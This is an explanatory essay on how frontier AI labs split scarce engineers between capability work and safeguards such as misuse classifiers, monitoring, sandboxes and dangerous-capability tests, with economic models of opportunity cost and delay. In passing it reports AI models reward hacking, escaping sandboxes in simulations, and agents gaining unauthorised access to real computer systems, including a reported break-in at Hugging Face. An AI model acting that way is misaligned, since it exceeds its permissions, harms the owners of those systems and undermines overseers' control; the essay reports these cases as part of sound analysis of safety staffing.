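# Why safeguards compete with capability work for engineers at frontier AI labs

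## What does a lab give up when it assigns an engineer to safeguards?

When a frontier lab assigns an engineer to safeguards, it gives up the capability work that person would otherwise have done. Frontier labs, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, train AI models at or near the highest capability reached so far and sell access to them. Capability work makes these models more able, faster, cheaper or easier to sell, while safeguards prevent, detect or limit harm from them. Few engineers can work on such models, and those who can are able to do either kind of work. Whether safeguards end up with too few people as a result depends partly on whose interests count.

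### What the engineers do

Anthropic's *Performance Engineer* is a typical capability job. The engineer makes models run faster on the company's hardware, for instance by writing GPU kernels (small programs that run on graphics processors), adapting a model to calculate with less precise numbers, or writing the algorithm that spreads customers' requests over many machines. An engineer in OpenAI's *Research Engineer, Codex* job works more directly on the model, building the tasks, automatic graders and training methods that teach new skills to OpenAI's agents (models that use tools to carry out long pieces of work, such as writing and debugging code).

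Safeguard work is more varied. Misuse classifiers are models that check the traffic between users and the main model and flag or block prohibited requests. Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025) describes classifiers that have to process trillions of tokens, the word fragments that a model reads and writes, without using much extra computing or blocking harmless requests. These aims conflict, so somebody has to keep adjusting the system. Someone in a job such as OpenAI's *Data Scientist, Preparedness* studies the harmless requests that a classifier blocked and the harmful ones that it missed, works out why, and recommends changes.

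Monitoring covers longer stretches of activity. An engineer in Anthropic's *Software Engineer, Safeguards* role builds systems that detect abuse by customers who connect their own software to the model, and that pass suspicious cases to analysts or act on them automatically. Some misuse is visible only in aggregate, such as an influence operation made up of many innocent-looking requests, so Anthropic also summarizes individual interactions and looks for signs of misuse across a whole account.

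A sandbox is an isolated computing environment meant to keep a model's actions away from real systems, and Anthropic's *Infrastructure Engineer, Sandboxing* builds and runs such environments at scale. Access controls limit which people and programs can reach customer data, outside networks or a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model). Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that the company reduced the number of accounts with standing access to weights or customer data and set its computing clusters to block outbound traffic by default. OpenAI's *Researcher, Agent Safety, Oversight and System Mitigations* designs automatic reviews of what an agent is about to do and plans how those reviews fit with sandboxes and permission limits.

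Dangerous-capability tests measure whether a model could do things such as help someone build a biological weapon or break into a company's network. OpenAI's *Researcher, Misalignment Research* role involves such tests, with the researcher turning demonstrations of how an AI system can go wrong into repeatable evaluations. Companies need the results to apply their own safety policies. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, compared twelve companies' policies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* and found that most set capability thresholds, which are levels of ability that would pose severe risk and call for stronger protections. The tests also take time just before a release. Some testers said they now get days with a new model instead of weeks, according to Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026).

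The remaining kind of safeguard work is checking training environments. A training environment is an automatically scored task that a lab uses to train a model by reinforcement learning, which rewards success. If the scoring has a flaw, the model can learn to collect the reward without doing the task, which researchers call reward hacking. An engineer in Anthropic's *Research Engineer, Reward Models Platform* role builds tools that detect this automatically. But by the spring of 2026, Anthropic says, it was producing environments faster than it could vet them, and a person still had to make a decision about each flagged environment. In April it froze changes to its production environments for about a month and flagged more than 10% of them, for faults ranging from reward hacking to broken tasks.

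To see what such faults can do, Anthropic trained a model on 80 real environments that earlier models had hacked or that reviewers had found hackable. In simulations, the resulting model tended to break out of its sandbox and attack other systems. Neither the same model before this training nor several of Anthropic's public models misbehaved as much, which is fair evidence that training on faulty environments can cause misbehaviour. Anthropic also suggests that its reviews may have prevented worse incidents. This is plausible but harder to check, because nobody can observe the production models it would have trained without them.

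Anthropic uses "safeguards" more narrowly. Its *Frontier Safety Roadmap* separates security (protecting models from theft and sabotage), safeguards (preventing dangerous use), alignment (ensuring that models do not cause harm of their own accord) and policy. The broader sense covers engineering work in the first three, because all of it draws on the same scarce staff.

### Why salary understates the cost

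When a lab assigns an engineer to safeguards, it gives up the most valuable other work that person could have done. OpenAI's *Researcher, Agent Safety, Training and Evaluations* role is open to people with no safety experience who understand frontier model research, and they could clearly do capability work instead. Other safeguard jobs draw on different skills. Anthropic, for example, prefers its safeguards software engineers to have a background in spam, fraud or abuse detection. A lab gives up less capability work when it assigns a fraud specialist who could not write a GPU kernel than when it assigns someone who trains models.

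Suppose an engineer earns $500,000 a year and could spend the year on software that would save the lab $5 million in computing. (The figures are invented.) The lab assigns her to monitoring instead. Its accounts list her salary under monitoring, but the lab would have paid that salary in either job. By moving her to monitoring, the lab gives up the $5 million saving, so the monitoring has to be worth more than $5 million to the lab for it to come out ahead.

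This reasoning depends on engineers being scarce. If the lab could hire an equally good engineer for another $500,000, it would give that person the computing work, keep the first engineer on monitoring, and pay only the extra salary. The opportunity cost exceeds the salary when the lab can't find such an engineer at that price.

Advertised pay is a poor guide to what a lab gives up when it assigns an engineer to safeguards. OpenAI offers the same base range, $380,000 to $500,000 plus equity, for the Codex job and the agent-oversight job, though one could earn the company far more than the other. Anthropic offers $350,000 to $850,000 for the performance engineer and $320,000 to $425,000 for the safeguards engineer. This difference is weak evidence that the performance engineer is worth more to the lab, because the jobs require different skills and the ranges leave out equity. Capability jobs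 don't always have the higher range either. OpenAI's *Research Engineer, Frontier Evals & Environments*, a job on a team that trains new capabilities, has a base range of $205,000 to $380,000, below that of the agent-oversight job.

### An example with ten engineers

A hypothetical lab has ten engineers, all equally good at both kinds of work. The first engineer on capabilities adds 20 to the company's value, and each one after that adds 2 less, down to 2 for the tenth. The first engineer on safeguards adds 8, and each one after that also adds 2 less, down to 0 for the fifth. These numbers are marginal returns, meaning the value added by one more engineer on a kind of work, not the average across everyone doing it. They fall because the lab gives its first engineers the most valuable tasks.

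A company that wants the highest total puts eight engineers on capabilities, where they add 104, and two on safeguards, where they add 14. Together they add 118. Moving the eighth capabilities engineer to safeguards would lose the 6 that engineer adds now and gain 4. The total would fall by 2, even though the wage bill would stay the same.

Suppose the lab pays each engineer 3 and could hire an eleventh at the same pay. Using that hire as a third safeguard engineer would cost 3 and produce work worth 4, so the lab would gain. If engineers are hard to find and the lab has to take one off a task worth 6 instead, the same safeguard is not worth building.

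The company would lose by moving an engineer from safeguards to capabilities, because its second safeguard engineer adds 6 and a ninth capability engineer would add only 4. Comparing averages would give the wrong answer, since capability engineers add 13 each on average and safeguard engineers add 7.

The example so far counts only the company's own gains. It leaves out externalities, which are costs or benefits that fall on people other than the company making the decision. Suppose each safeguard engineer also spares outsiders harm worth 7. Counting everyone, successive safeguard engineers then add 15, 13, 11, 9 and 7. Assigning the third adds 11 and loses 6 in capability work, the fourth adds 9 and loses 8, and a fifth would add 7 and lose 10. The best split overall is therefore six engineers on capabilities and four on safeguards.

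| Capabilities / safeguards | Value to the company | Harm spared to outsiders | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 / 1 | 116 | 7 | 123 |
| 8 / 2 | 118 | 14 | 132 |
| 7 / 3 | 116 | 21 | 137 |
| 6 / 4 | 110 | 28 | 138 |
| 5 / 5 | 100 | 35 | 135 |

If the company moves two of its eight capability engineers to safeguards, raising the number there from two to four, it loses 8 and spares outsiders a further loss of 14. Because that benefit goes to outsiders, the company may stop at two safeguard engineers even if it understands its own business perfectly.

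Harm of this sort does occur. In July 2026 Anthropic reported three incidents in which its models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during tests of their hacking ability. The incidents harmed the owners of those systems and also Anthropic, which paused its outside hacking tests of unreleased models and some of its training.

The best split depends on the size of the externality, which is very hard to measure. In the example, a third safeguard engineer is worthwhile for the lab and outsiders combined only if each safeguard engineer spares outsiders harm worth more than 2. A fourth is worthwhile only above 6, and a fifth only above 10. Capability work can also benefit outsiders, for example through cheaper medical research. If each capability engineer brought them benefits worth 7, eight and two would again be the best split. Someone who thinks that more capable models put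 outsiders at greater risk would instead subtract from the value of capability work and move more engineers to safeguards. Much disagreement about how labs should use their engineers is about how much each kind of work helps or harms outsiders.

The example also simplifies by treating a safeguard's value as fixed, although a more capable model can make the same safeguard worth more. It also assumes that the company weighs what it gains against what it gives up at every step. *Efficient tradeoffs and the safety-usefulness tradeoff model*, from the AI safety research group Redwood Research, cautions that developers do not always choose safety measures by comparing how much safety each one adds with what they give up for it.

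### Three claims that people run together

The complaint that labs neglect safeguards can mean any of the following:

- Safeguards get fewer people than capability work.
- Safeguards get fewer people than would serve the company.
- Safeguards get fewer people than would serve society.

In the ten-engineer example, the lab puts eight engineers on capabilities and two on safeguards. Two is the best number for the company but too few for society. If the lab had put only one engineer on safeguards, that would have been too few for the company as well. If there were no harm to outsiders, two would be enough for both the company and society, though safeguards would still have fewer people than capabilities.

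A head count can show whether safeguards get fewer engineers than capability work, but not whether they get too few, since two out of ten may be the right number. To show that a lab is understaffing safeguards against its own interests, one would need evidence that another safeguards engineer would have benefited it more than the capability work forgone. Statements by the labs sometimes point that way. Anthropic concluded after its July incidents that its hacking tests had largely relied on one layer of defence "where we needed several". Anthropic is best placed to know this, though it had the benefit of hindsight. But the gap may have come from where the existing engineers were looking, and more of them might have missed it too. To show that safeguards are understaffed from society's point of view, one would instead need to estimate what outsiders stand to lose from weak safeguards and gain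 from capability work.

Better information may be enough to change a lab's mind if it has misjudged its own interests, but if the harm falls on outsiders, a well-informed lab still has the same reason to stop at two.

### Work that serves both ends

It is hard to count the engineers a lab assigns to safeguards, because some safeguards work also improves capabilities. The clearest case is making a model follow instructions. OpenAI lists this among the aims of the Codex research team, and its job post for a *Research Engineer/Research Scientist* on another product team lists both safety and instruction following as focus areas. Customers want a model that does what they ask, and the same trait helps keep the model within limits. Anthropic now asks outside testers to word each limit as an instruction, such as "You should not access the internet", which is useful only if the model follows it.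 But a model that follows instructions well may also follow a criminal's, so labs still need classifiers to guard against that.

Other jobs mix safeguards and capability work in varying proportions. Anthropic's *Research Engineer, Environment Scaling* creates training environments for new capabilities and also improves the checks that catch reward hacking in them. OpenAI's frontier evaluations engineer measures what models can do and uses the results to help steer the largest training runs. Anthropic's sandboxing team is part of its research organisation and has to meet research and product demand as well as keep models isolated. Part of the agent-oversight job at OpenAI is to reduce unnecessary blocks and delays, so that the safeguard disrupts users less.

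A lab needs little persuading to build a safeguard that also improves the product. If an engineer's project adds 9 to the product and saves the company 3 in avoided trouble, it is worth 12, and in the ten-engineer example it would rank ahead of the sixth capability engineer, who adds 10. It is harder to get staff for a safeguard that does nothing for the product, such as a second barrier around a test environment whose first barrier appears to be holding.

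## Why can't the labs hire their way out of the shortage?

A lab may have to take engineers off the product to build that second barrier, because it can't hire a good engineer whenever it has work for one. Experienced people are few, newcomers take time to become useful, and the work has grown faster than the staff. The leading labs have the money to hire. Financial Express' *From AI safety startup to Wall Street* reports that Anthropic raised $30 billion in February 2026 and another $65 billion in May. Anthropic has $131 billion in cash out of $141 billion raised, according to Mowshowitz (2026) in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*. OpenAI raised $122 billion earlier in 2026, according to Big Technology's *Greg Brockman On OpenAI's Plan To Win*. Yet in spring 2026 Anthropic could not check its training environments as fast as it produced them.

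### What the labs pay

The bidding for AI staff escalated in the summer of 2025, when Meta was recruiting for a new AI lab. In June, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said Meta had offered members of his staff signing bonuses of $100 million. Meta's chief technology officer, Andrew Bosworth, told Meta employees that only a few people in senior roles had received offers that large. The size of a typical offer is uncertain, because Altman had a reason to make a rival look desperate and Bosworth had a reason to calm his own staff. In August, OpenAI gave one-time bonuses to members of its research and engineering teams. Some received several million dollars, according to a Wall Street Journal report that CTech summarizes.

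More recent figures are available for Anthropic and OpenAI. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's Potential $1.5T IPO Could Turn Early Employees Into Centi-Millionaires* reports the staff numbers and stock awards that Anthropic published in October 2026, in the registration statement for its planned share listing. TechSpot and The Decoder's *OpenAI's stock compensation averages $1.5 million per employee* report figures from data that OpenAI had shown to investors and that the Wall Street Journal obtained. Anthropic's figures are more reliable because a company is legally liable for false statements in a registration statement. Fore (2026), in *Anthropic's potential $2 trillion IPO could turn staff into millionaires*, gives Anthropic's advertised salaries and open positions.

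| | Figure | Date | Origin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: employees | 5,300, up from about 940 at the end of 2024 | September 2026 | Company filing |
| Anthropic: cost of stock awards still to be recorded | $23.7 billion | June 2026 | Company filing |
| Anthropic: base salary of a staff software engineer | $320,000 to $405,000 | August 2026 | Company job offers, in a press report |
| Anthropic: open positions | Over 500, including more than 60 in AI research and engineering and 47 in security | August 2026 | Press report |
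| OpenAI: employees | About 4,000 | 2025 | Press report on investor data |
| OpenAI: average stock pay | $1.5 million per employee | 2025 | Press report on investor data |

OpenAI's stock pay came to about $6 billion, or 46% of its revenue, compared with an average of about 6% across 18 technology companies. Anthropic expects to record $23.7 billion in stock pay as an expense over roughly two years, or about $4.5 million per employee. That average includes recruiters and sales staff, and an experienced researcher probably gets much more.

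Safety and security teams are hiring too. In July 2026 Anthropic was looking for 32 specialists to prevent misuse of its models, according to OECD's *Anthropic Hires AI Safety Experts to Prevent Catastrophic Misuse*, an AI-generated summary of press reports and so a weak source. In August the company's 47 security vacancies made up about 9% of its open positions. Vacancies are a poor guide to team size, since a large team that nobody leaves may have none, but they do suggest that Anthropic was willing to pay for more security staff than it had.

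The labs can afford such pay because each employee brings in so much revenue. Anthropic's revenue per employee rose from $1.4 million to $6.6 million in a year, according to Mint's *Anthropic's IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers*. Its total revenue grew by about 1,200% that year, and its staff by about 170%.

Higher pay moves experienced engineers from one lab to another, but in the short run it does not create more of them. Labs also find it hard to limit raises to new hires. If a lab pays 200 engineers $2 million a year each, offers $2.5 million to attract one more, and then has to match that for the other 200, the new hire adds $102.5 million to its annual payroll. OpenAI's August 2025 bonuses went to existing employees, which fits this pattern, though companies pay bonuses for other reasons too.

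### What money does not buy quickly

Few people have trained a model at today's scale, because there have been few training runs that large. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, said in a September 2026 interview that GPT-6 Astra was the first model the company had trained on more than 100,000 GPUs, according to Bu Shuqing's summary for the Chinese news site Wallstreetcn. Before that run, nobody could have learned at OpenAI how to manage one of that size.

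Larger runs are harder to manage partly because hardware fails. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports that Meta's training run on about 16,000 GPUs had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, or about one every three hours. At the same rate per GPU, a run on 100,000 would be interrupted about every half hour, so engineers have to design it to recover quickly. Someone who has only worked with a few dozen GPUs may never have faced this problem.

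People can learn such work on the job. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said in November 2024 that the company had focused on hiring senior people from top companies and theoretical physicists who learn fast, according to Contrary Research. But he also said that after growing from about 300 to 950 people in less than a year, Anthropic had deliberately slowed hiring to keep up quality, arguing that "talent density beats talent mass." The slowdown did not last, and the company has since grown more than fivefold.

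As a result, most of Anthropic's staff are new. At most 18% of those who worked there in September 2026 had been there since 2024, and at least 63% had arrived within the past year. Colleagues who know the systems have to spend time explaining them to each newcomer and checking the newcomer's work. Frederick Brooks, who had managed the development of an operating system at IBM, wrote in *The Mythical Man-Month* (1975) that adding people to a late software project makes it later. This is partly because the people who train the newcomers would otherwise be finishing the project, and partly because larger teams need more coordination. Growing a team from five people to ten raises the number of pairs who may need to talk to each other from 10 to 45.

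Anthropic had about 1.7 recent hires for every longer-serving employee. If each recent hire took up a tenth of a longer-serving colleague's time, those colleagues would lose 17% of their working hours. The tenth is invented, and many of the new staff are not engineers. The loss is temporary, and after a year or two a lab that keeps hiring good people should have gained much more working time than it lost. But if a lab needs a monitoring system before next month's release, hiring someone today probably won't get it built sooner.

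New engineers are slow partly because their colleagues leave much of what they know unwritten. A new engineer can work out from the code what a training system does, but often not why someone chose a particular setting, which alarms are harmless, or what went wrong the last time someone changed the system. Work on safeguards depends on the same knowledge. An engineer adding a classifier that can stop a response halfway through has to understand how the lab's system divides customers' requests among machines, and the colleague who understands that system best may be busy making it faster.

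A lab can write some of this knowledge down. OpenAI prepared instructions to teach its models the company's way of doing things, but Brockman said Astra performed better without some of them. The instructions may have been poor, or a capable newcomer may need less guidance than insiders think.

Security limits how many people can do some of the work. A thief could bribe anyone who can copy a model's weights, or take over their account. If each account independently had a one-in-a-thousand chance of being broken into each year, the yearly chance of at least one break-in would be about 10% with 100 accounts and 63% with 1,000. Anthropic has therefore had good reason to reduce the number of accounts with standing access. As a result, new engineers can't immediately join projects that require the weights, such as changing how a model runs on the company's hardware. They have to wait for permission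 or hand that part of the job to a colleague. Other safeguard work is easier to open to new people, since those who review suspicious conversations or write tests usually need only the model's answers.

High pay can also work against a lab that wants its staff to care about safety. Anthropic reportedly asks candidates how they would feel if it gave up its AI ambitions for safety reasons and its stock fell to zero. Fore quotes one who admitted to answering that this would not make them happy. Rejecting such people leaves Anthropic with fewer engineers to choose from, but hiring them may leave it with staff who resist costly safety decisions. The question may also be a poor way to identify them, because candidates can learn what the company wants to hear, and some already spend more than $4,000 on interview coaching.

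Making employees wealthy also doesn't guarantee that they stay. In April 2026 Anthropic completed an offer in which selected shareholders, including current and former employees, sold about $4.66 billion of stock. An engineer who has sold enough shares to retire has less reason to stay for the next stock award.

### How computing power makes engineers more valuable

Engineers at a frontier lab direct a great deal of computing power. Anthropic spent $8.95 billion on computing and infrastructure in the first half of 2026, up from $2.33 billion a year earlier, according to The Indian Express' *What Anthropic's IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues, existential risks*. An engineer who found a way to cut that bill by 1% would have saved the company about $90 million in six months, compared with $23 million a year earlier. Few discoveries apply to all of a lab's computing, which includes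 both research and serving customers, but the savings from a narrower improvement would have grown at the same rate if spending on the computing it affected had grown as fast as the total bill.

Economists call two resources complements when more of one makes the other more productive. Suppose a lab's output is the square root of the product of its number of engineers and its units of compute. With 100 of each, output is 100, and another engineer adds about 0.5. If the lab buys 300 more units of compute, output rises to 200 and another engineer adds about 1. If it instead doubles its engineers and keeps compute at 100, the next engineer adds only about 0.35, because more people are sharing the same machines.

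Anthropic's computing bill almost quadrupled while its staff grew to 2.7 times its earlier size, so its spending on compute per employee rose by roughly 40%, although the bill and staff figures cover periods that do not match exactly. According to Mint, the company has also committed to $900.9 billion in long-term purchases and leases, mostly for computing, with about half due by 2030. If its staff grows more slowly than its compute, each engineer's time may become even more valuable.

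Compute is also in short supply. In April 2026, OpenAI president Greg Brockman said the company would not have enough even for its top two priorities, a personal assistant and an AI that can solve hard problems (Kantrowitz, *OpenAI President Greg Brockman*). An engineer who frees compute therefore lets the lab do work it otherwise couldn't do, which can be worth more than the market price of the compute saved.

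According to the Brazilian magazine Exame (2026), Brockman said in a Bloomberg podcast of 14 September 2026 that the hardest problem at OpenAI is deciding who gets the available compute. He compared it to allocating capital and said that he does as little of it as possible, leaving decisions about research compute to "Mark" and "Jakob", presumably Mark Chen, the chief research officer, and Jakub Pachocki, the chief scientist. A safety team at OpenAI may therefore have all the engineers it needs and still have to compete with capability research for GPUs.

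In the interview about Astra, Brockman said that a large amount of compute had gone into safety and alignment, and that both had to advance together with capability as equally important requirements. He was a company president describing a model he was about to release, and he gave no figure, so outsiders cannot judge how large the amount was. He also said that these requirements were becoming bottlenecks in development. If so, more people working on safety could speed up the whole company.

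More compute can make safeguard engineers more valuable too. A misuse classifier that checks every request costs more to run as traffic grows, so an engineer who makes it 10% cheaper saves more money. Growth in compute draws engineers away from safeguards only if it raises the value of capability work more than the value of safeguard work.

### Who can switch between the two kinds of work

Infrastructure engineers, who keep large numbers of machines working together, can switch fairly easily between capability work and safeguards. Someone who builds environments for training a model can also build sandboxes to contain one. Inference engineers, who make trained models answer requests quickly and cheaply, can do the same for misuse classifiers. A security engineer can protect a model's weights or help a new product meet a corporate customer's security requirements. Anthropic and OpenAI both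 moved engineers to security work in 2026, which suggests they thought many engineers could switch. Even so, engineers who change teams need time to learn the new system, and a short transfer may end soon after they become useful.

Other safeguard staff have no comparable capability job to go to. As with the fraud specialist, a lab gives up little capability work by employing a biologist who knows which questions could help someone make a dangerous virus. But somebody has to turn the biologist's judgments into a classifier or an automated test, and that person could often be improving the model instead.

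Some alignment researchers have the skills for capability work but would refuse to do it. If the company in the ten-engineer example hires such a researcher as its third person on safeguards, it gives up only her pay of 3 for work worth 4, provided she needs nothing else that is scarce. If her experiments used compute that would have added 2 to capability work, the company would give up 5 in all and would do better not to hire her.

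It is hard to say how many researchers fall into this group, because a refusal may depend on the task and the employer. One researcher might refuse to speed up training but be happy to make a model follow instructions better, which also improves the product. Another might accept capability work at a lab she trusts, because she believes a careful company should stay at the frontier, but refuse it elsewhere. The lab gives up little by assigning the first researcher to alignment, but it may give up a good deal by assigning the second there.

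A lab can therefore expand some of its alignment research without losing much capability work, if it has the compute. This is harder with classifiers, sandboxes and access controls, because the engineers who can build them are largely the same infrastructure, inference and security engineers its product teams want.

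## What does capability work earn a lab, and what do safeguards earn it?

Product teams want those engineers because the labs' sales have grown so fast. Anthropic's run rate, its current revenue scaled up to a full year, was about $81 billion at the end of October 2026 (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026*, 2026), a figure the company published in a filing with the US securities regulator. OpenAI's was about $50 billion at the end of November, the same as two months earlier (EconoTimes, *OpenAI’s Annualized Revenue Holds at About $50 Billion Through November*, 2026), but that is a press figure the company has not confirmed.

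### Revenue per employee

The table adds third-quarter results from Financial Express's *Anthropic revised S-1* and PYMNTS's *OpenAI Revenue Hits $10 Billion As Losses Mount* (2026), and OpenAI's headcount from Infobae's *cuánto gana un empleado de OpenAI en Reino Unido* (2026). The last row is the run rate divided by headcount.

| | Anthropic (company filings) | OpenAI (press reports, unconfirmed) |
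|---|---|---|
| Run rate | About $81 billion, end of October 2026 | About $50 billion, end of November 2026 |
| Revenue, July to September 2026 | $17.0 billion | About $10 billion |
| Operating loss, July to September 2026 | $0.57 billion | $10.9 billion |
| Employees | About 5,300, September 2026 | About 4,000, probably 2025 |
| Run rate per employee | $15.3 million | $12.5 million |

The two run rates are not directly comparable. Anthropic counts what cloud companies such as Amazon earn by selling its models, while OpenAI leaves such sales out, according to Asianet Newsable's *MSFT, ORCL, NVDA, QQQ In Focus*. OpenAI's investors estimated its September revenue on Anthropic's basis at about $70 billion. That estimate is shaky because they reached it by adding 70% growth to their own estimate of $40 billion for August, according to Business Today's *OpenAI revenue correction exposes $20 billion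 estimate gap*. Still, the true gap between the companies is probably smaller than $31 billion.

A run rate is usually one month's sales multiplied by twelve. Critics quoted in Hürriyet Daily News' *OpenAI revenue gap sparks fresh scrutiny of AI valuations* call this practice imprecise or even misleading. Anthropic's third-quarter revenue multiplied by four is only $68 billion. The company also warned investors that its growth may slow sharply, according to *Anthropic Says Its Revenue Run Rate Jumped* (Ehsan, 2026).

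Revenue per employee depends heavily on the period measured. Anthropic's own figure of $6.6 million is less than half the one in the table because it uses revenue from the past twelve months. TechSpot's *OpenAI made $13 billion in 2025 and lost $21 billion doing it* (2026) puts OpenAI's 2025 revenue at $13.07 billion, or $3.3 million for each of 4,000 employees.

None of these averages shows what one more engineer would add. If an Anthropic engineer resigned, customers would keep paying for the existing models, so the company would not lose $15.3 million a year. Much of the revenue also pays for computing. According to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Narrows Revenue Gap With OpenAI Ahead of Its IPO*, Anthropic took in $1.70 for each dollar it spent on computing in the third quarter, so about 59 cents of every dollar of revenue went to computing.

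Over the past year Anthropic added roughly $32 billion in annual revenue and 3,300 employees, or nearly $10 million per additional employee. These totals don't show how much revenue Anthropic would have gained without the new employees, because they arrived along with better models, more computing and many new customers. An engineer who rescues a stalled training run may be worth far more than the average, and most are probably worth less.

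The link to sales is easier to see for capability work than for safeguards. An analyst interviewed in Morningstar's *How Anthropic makes money* names Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, as the biggest cause of the company's revenue growth. As models improve, customers give agents longer tasks, which use more of the tokens Anthropic charges for. Much of the growth therefore comes from existing customers. The Indian Express explains that a group of customers who had spent $100 on Claude a year earlier were spending about $900 by September 2026.

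### What a week's delay costs

One way to value capability work is to ask what a lab would lose if everything happened later. Let R(t) be the run rate at time t, in dollars a year. If the whole path of revenue slips by a time d, the lab earns R(t − d) at each moment instead of R(t). Over a period from 0 to T it loses

∫₀ᵀ [R(t) − R(t − d)] dt ≈ d × [R(T) − R(0)].

The loss roughly equals the length of the delay times the rise in the run rate. Suppose the run rate rises from $65 billion to $100 billion a year, and the whole rise comes a week late. The lab gets an extra week at the old rate, worth $1.25 billion, but misses a week at the new rate, worth $1.92 billion. It loses the difference, about $0.67 billion. The loss is the same whether the rise takes three months or a year, and whether or not it is steady.

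Anthropic's run rate was $65 billion at the end of July, but the $100 billion figure is a press projection that the company has not confirmed. PYMNTS reports that investors at one point cut their year-end forecasts to about $74 billion. A week's delay would cost $0.17 billion at that figure and $0.31 billion at the $81 billion that Anthropic reported for October.

The formula puts OpenAI's cost of delay between September and November at zero, because its sales were flat and it would have earned the same a week later. The cost depends on growth, so a lab with large but steady revenue loses little revenue by slowing down. However, OpenAI's sales may have been flat partly because of a delay. According to Business Today, it had cancelled the planned launch of GPT-6.1 Astra after the model failed to meet safety standards. If that model would have brought in new customers, OpenAI lost growth that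 its revenue figures don't show.

The formula assumes that a delay pushes back all of the lab's revenue, including sales unrelated to the next model, and that the lab never catches up. Both assumptions make the estimate too high. It also assumes that no customer leaves for good because of the delay, which makes the estimate too low. The formula measures lost revenue rather than lost profit, but the two are similar if the lab has already paid for the computing it would have used.

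The result is also not the value of one engineer, since few engineers could hold up an entire company for a week by leaving. Suppose a lab has 500 equally productive capability engineers, and losing one slows all its progress by 1/500. After a year the lab would be 17.5 hours behind, or about a tenth of a week. That would cost between $30 million and $70 million, depending on whether the run rate rises to $81 billion or $100 billion. Even this is probably far too much, because colleagues would take over her most urgent work and many projects are waiting for computing, not people. If the lab slowed by only a tenth as much, it would lose $3 million to $7 million. (The 500 and the tenth are invented.)

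A lab can also lose its lead by delaying a release. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, combines the results of many tests into a capability index. It found that the lead on this index lasted a median of about seven weeks. If a lab releases its model a week late and its rival keeps to schedule, a seven-week lead shrinks to six.

It is less clear how much money a lead brings in. Mowshowitz attributes Anthropic's slower growth in the third quarter partly to its models being worse in practice than its rivals'. In the same quarter, OpenAI's revenue rose by nearly 50% as demand for its newer models and business products picked up, according to an unnamed source in The Information's *OpenAI Revenue Jumps to $10 Billion in Third Quarter*. Both accounts suggest that some spending goes to whichever lab has the better model. But Anthropic's revenue grew by 47% that quarter, so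 it did not lose most of its customers by falling behind for a few weeks.

### What safeguards earn

Large companies commonly ask a software supplier for an independent security audit before they sign a contract. Access controls that help a lab pass such an audit therefore bring in sales, and they are the safeguards whose financial value is easiest to estimate. Financial Express reports that around 250 customers each brought Anthropic at least $10 million in the year to September. Losing ten of them over a leak of customer data would cost the company at least $100 million a year.

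Buyers also care about what a lab does with their data. Mowshowitz lists "data retention issues" with Anthropic's model Fable among the reasons for its difficult quarter. If he is right, customers held back because they worried about how their information would be protected. Better security would address that concern, but some monitoring could make it worse, because looking for misuse across a whole account requires the lab to keep records of the customer's activity.

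Safeguards can prevent outages too, for example by stopping someone who floods the service with automated requests. At an annual revenue run rate of $81 billion, Anthropic takes in about $9 million an hour. An hour's outage would cost it less than that, because subscribers have already paid and many other customers would run their tasks later. But repeated outages could persuade customers to send work to a competitor.

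Stopping abusive customers brings a lab mixed returns, because those customers pay. Anthropic estimates that 5% to 7% of its 2026 revenue came from customers who broke its terms of service, according to Mint. For the first nine months of the year, that would be $1.7 billion to $2.3 billion. Some of it probably came from distillation, in which another developer trains a model on Claude's answers. Anthropic is trying to limit distillation even though it brings in revenue, as Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Heads Into IPO With $567M Operating Loss, 1,127% Revenue Growth* points out.

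An engineer who blocks these accounts therefore reduces sales at first. The company may still gain overall, because distillation helps competitors catch up and blocking it frees computing capacity for other customers. In the third quarter Anthropic was so short of capacity that it bought $5 billion of computing on short-term contracts, which cost considerably more than long-term ones and helped turn a profit into a loss.

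A safeguard can earn much more by preventing an incident that would stop the company's work. The Indian Express reports that Anthropic told investors it had delayed training a powerful new model over security concerns. The cost-of-delay formula also applies to such stoppages. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a team of 20 engineers reduces the chance of a two-week stoppage this year from 30% to 20%. At $0.31 billion a week, the stoppage would cost $0.62 billion, so the team saves the company $62 million on average, or about $3 million per engineer.

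This is at the bottom of the $3 million to $7 million range for a capability engineer. A slightly longer stoppage or a slightly more effective team would put the safeguard engineers ahead. The comparison is too rough to show which kind of work pays better, but it shows that safeguards can compete on commercial grounds at a lab that expects to stop work after a serious failure. The same team would save much less at a lab that would keep working.

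Labs can also sell security directly. In August 2026 OpenAI hired Dali Rajic, formerly president of the cybersecurity company Wiz, to run its sales, according to a Bloomberg report relayed in 凤凰网's *OpenAI被曝ARR破2000亿，官宣首席营收官再换帅* (2026). The Information's *Brockman Pushes OpenAI Toward Cybersecurity* describes the company's move into that market. But finding weaknesses in customers' software is itself a capability, and an engineer who improves it is not making OpenAI's own models safer. Such a product gives a lab a financial reason to build safeguards mainly where the lab needs access controls to sell it to defenders while keeping it from criminals.

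### Do buyers pay for safety or leave after failures?

Forrester's *Anthropic's Proposed IPO Will Change The Economics Of Enterprise AI* says companies that buy AI care about trust as well as cost. That is an analyst's judgment, and it doesn't establish how much buyers would pay for trust. A better test is what customers did after the labs' failures in 2026.

In July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and Anthropic reported its three cases of unauthorised access. OpenAI's sales still rose by nearly 50% that quarter and Anthropic's by 47%, and Anthropic's run rate grew by $16 billion between the end of July and the end of October. Sales would probably not have grown so fast if many customers had left over the incidents.

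This is evidence against a large, immediate loss of customers, but it doesn't rule out a smaller or later one. Sales might have grown faster without the incidents, and a company that has built its software around one model may need months to switch. The victims also weren't the lab's customers. A customer can disapprove of a break-in at another company and still find the model useful, but it might cancel its contract if its own files leaked.

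OpenAI's flat run rate between September and November could reflect a delayed reaction to months of bad news about its agents, or it could just as easily reflect the cancelled launch and competition from Anthropic. It is also hard to tell whether buyers prefer safer suppliers, because both leading suppliers had just had similar failures, and a worried customer would have had to give up some capability to find a lab without a comparable record.

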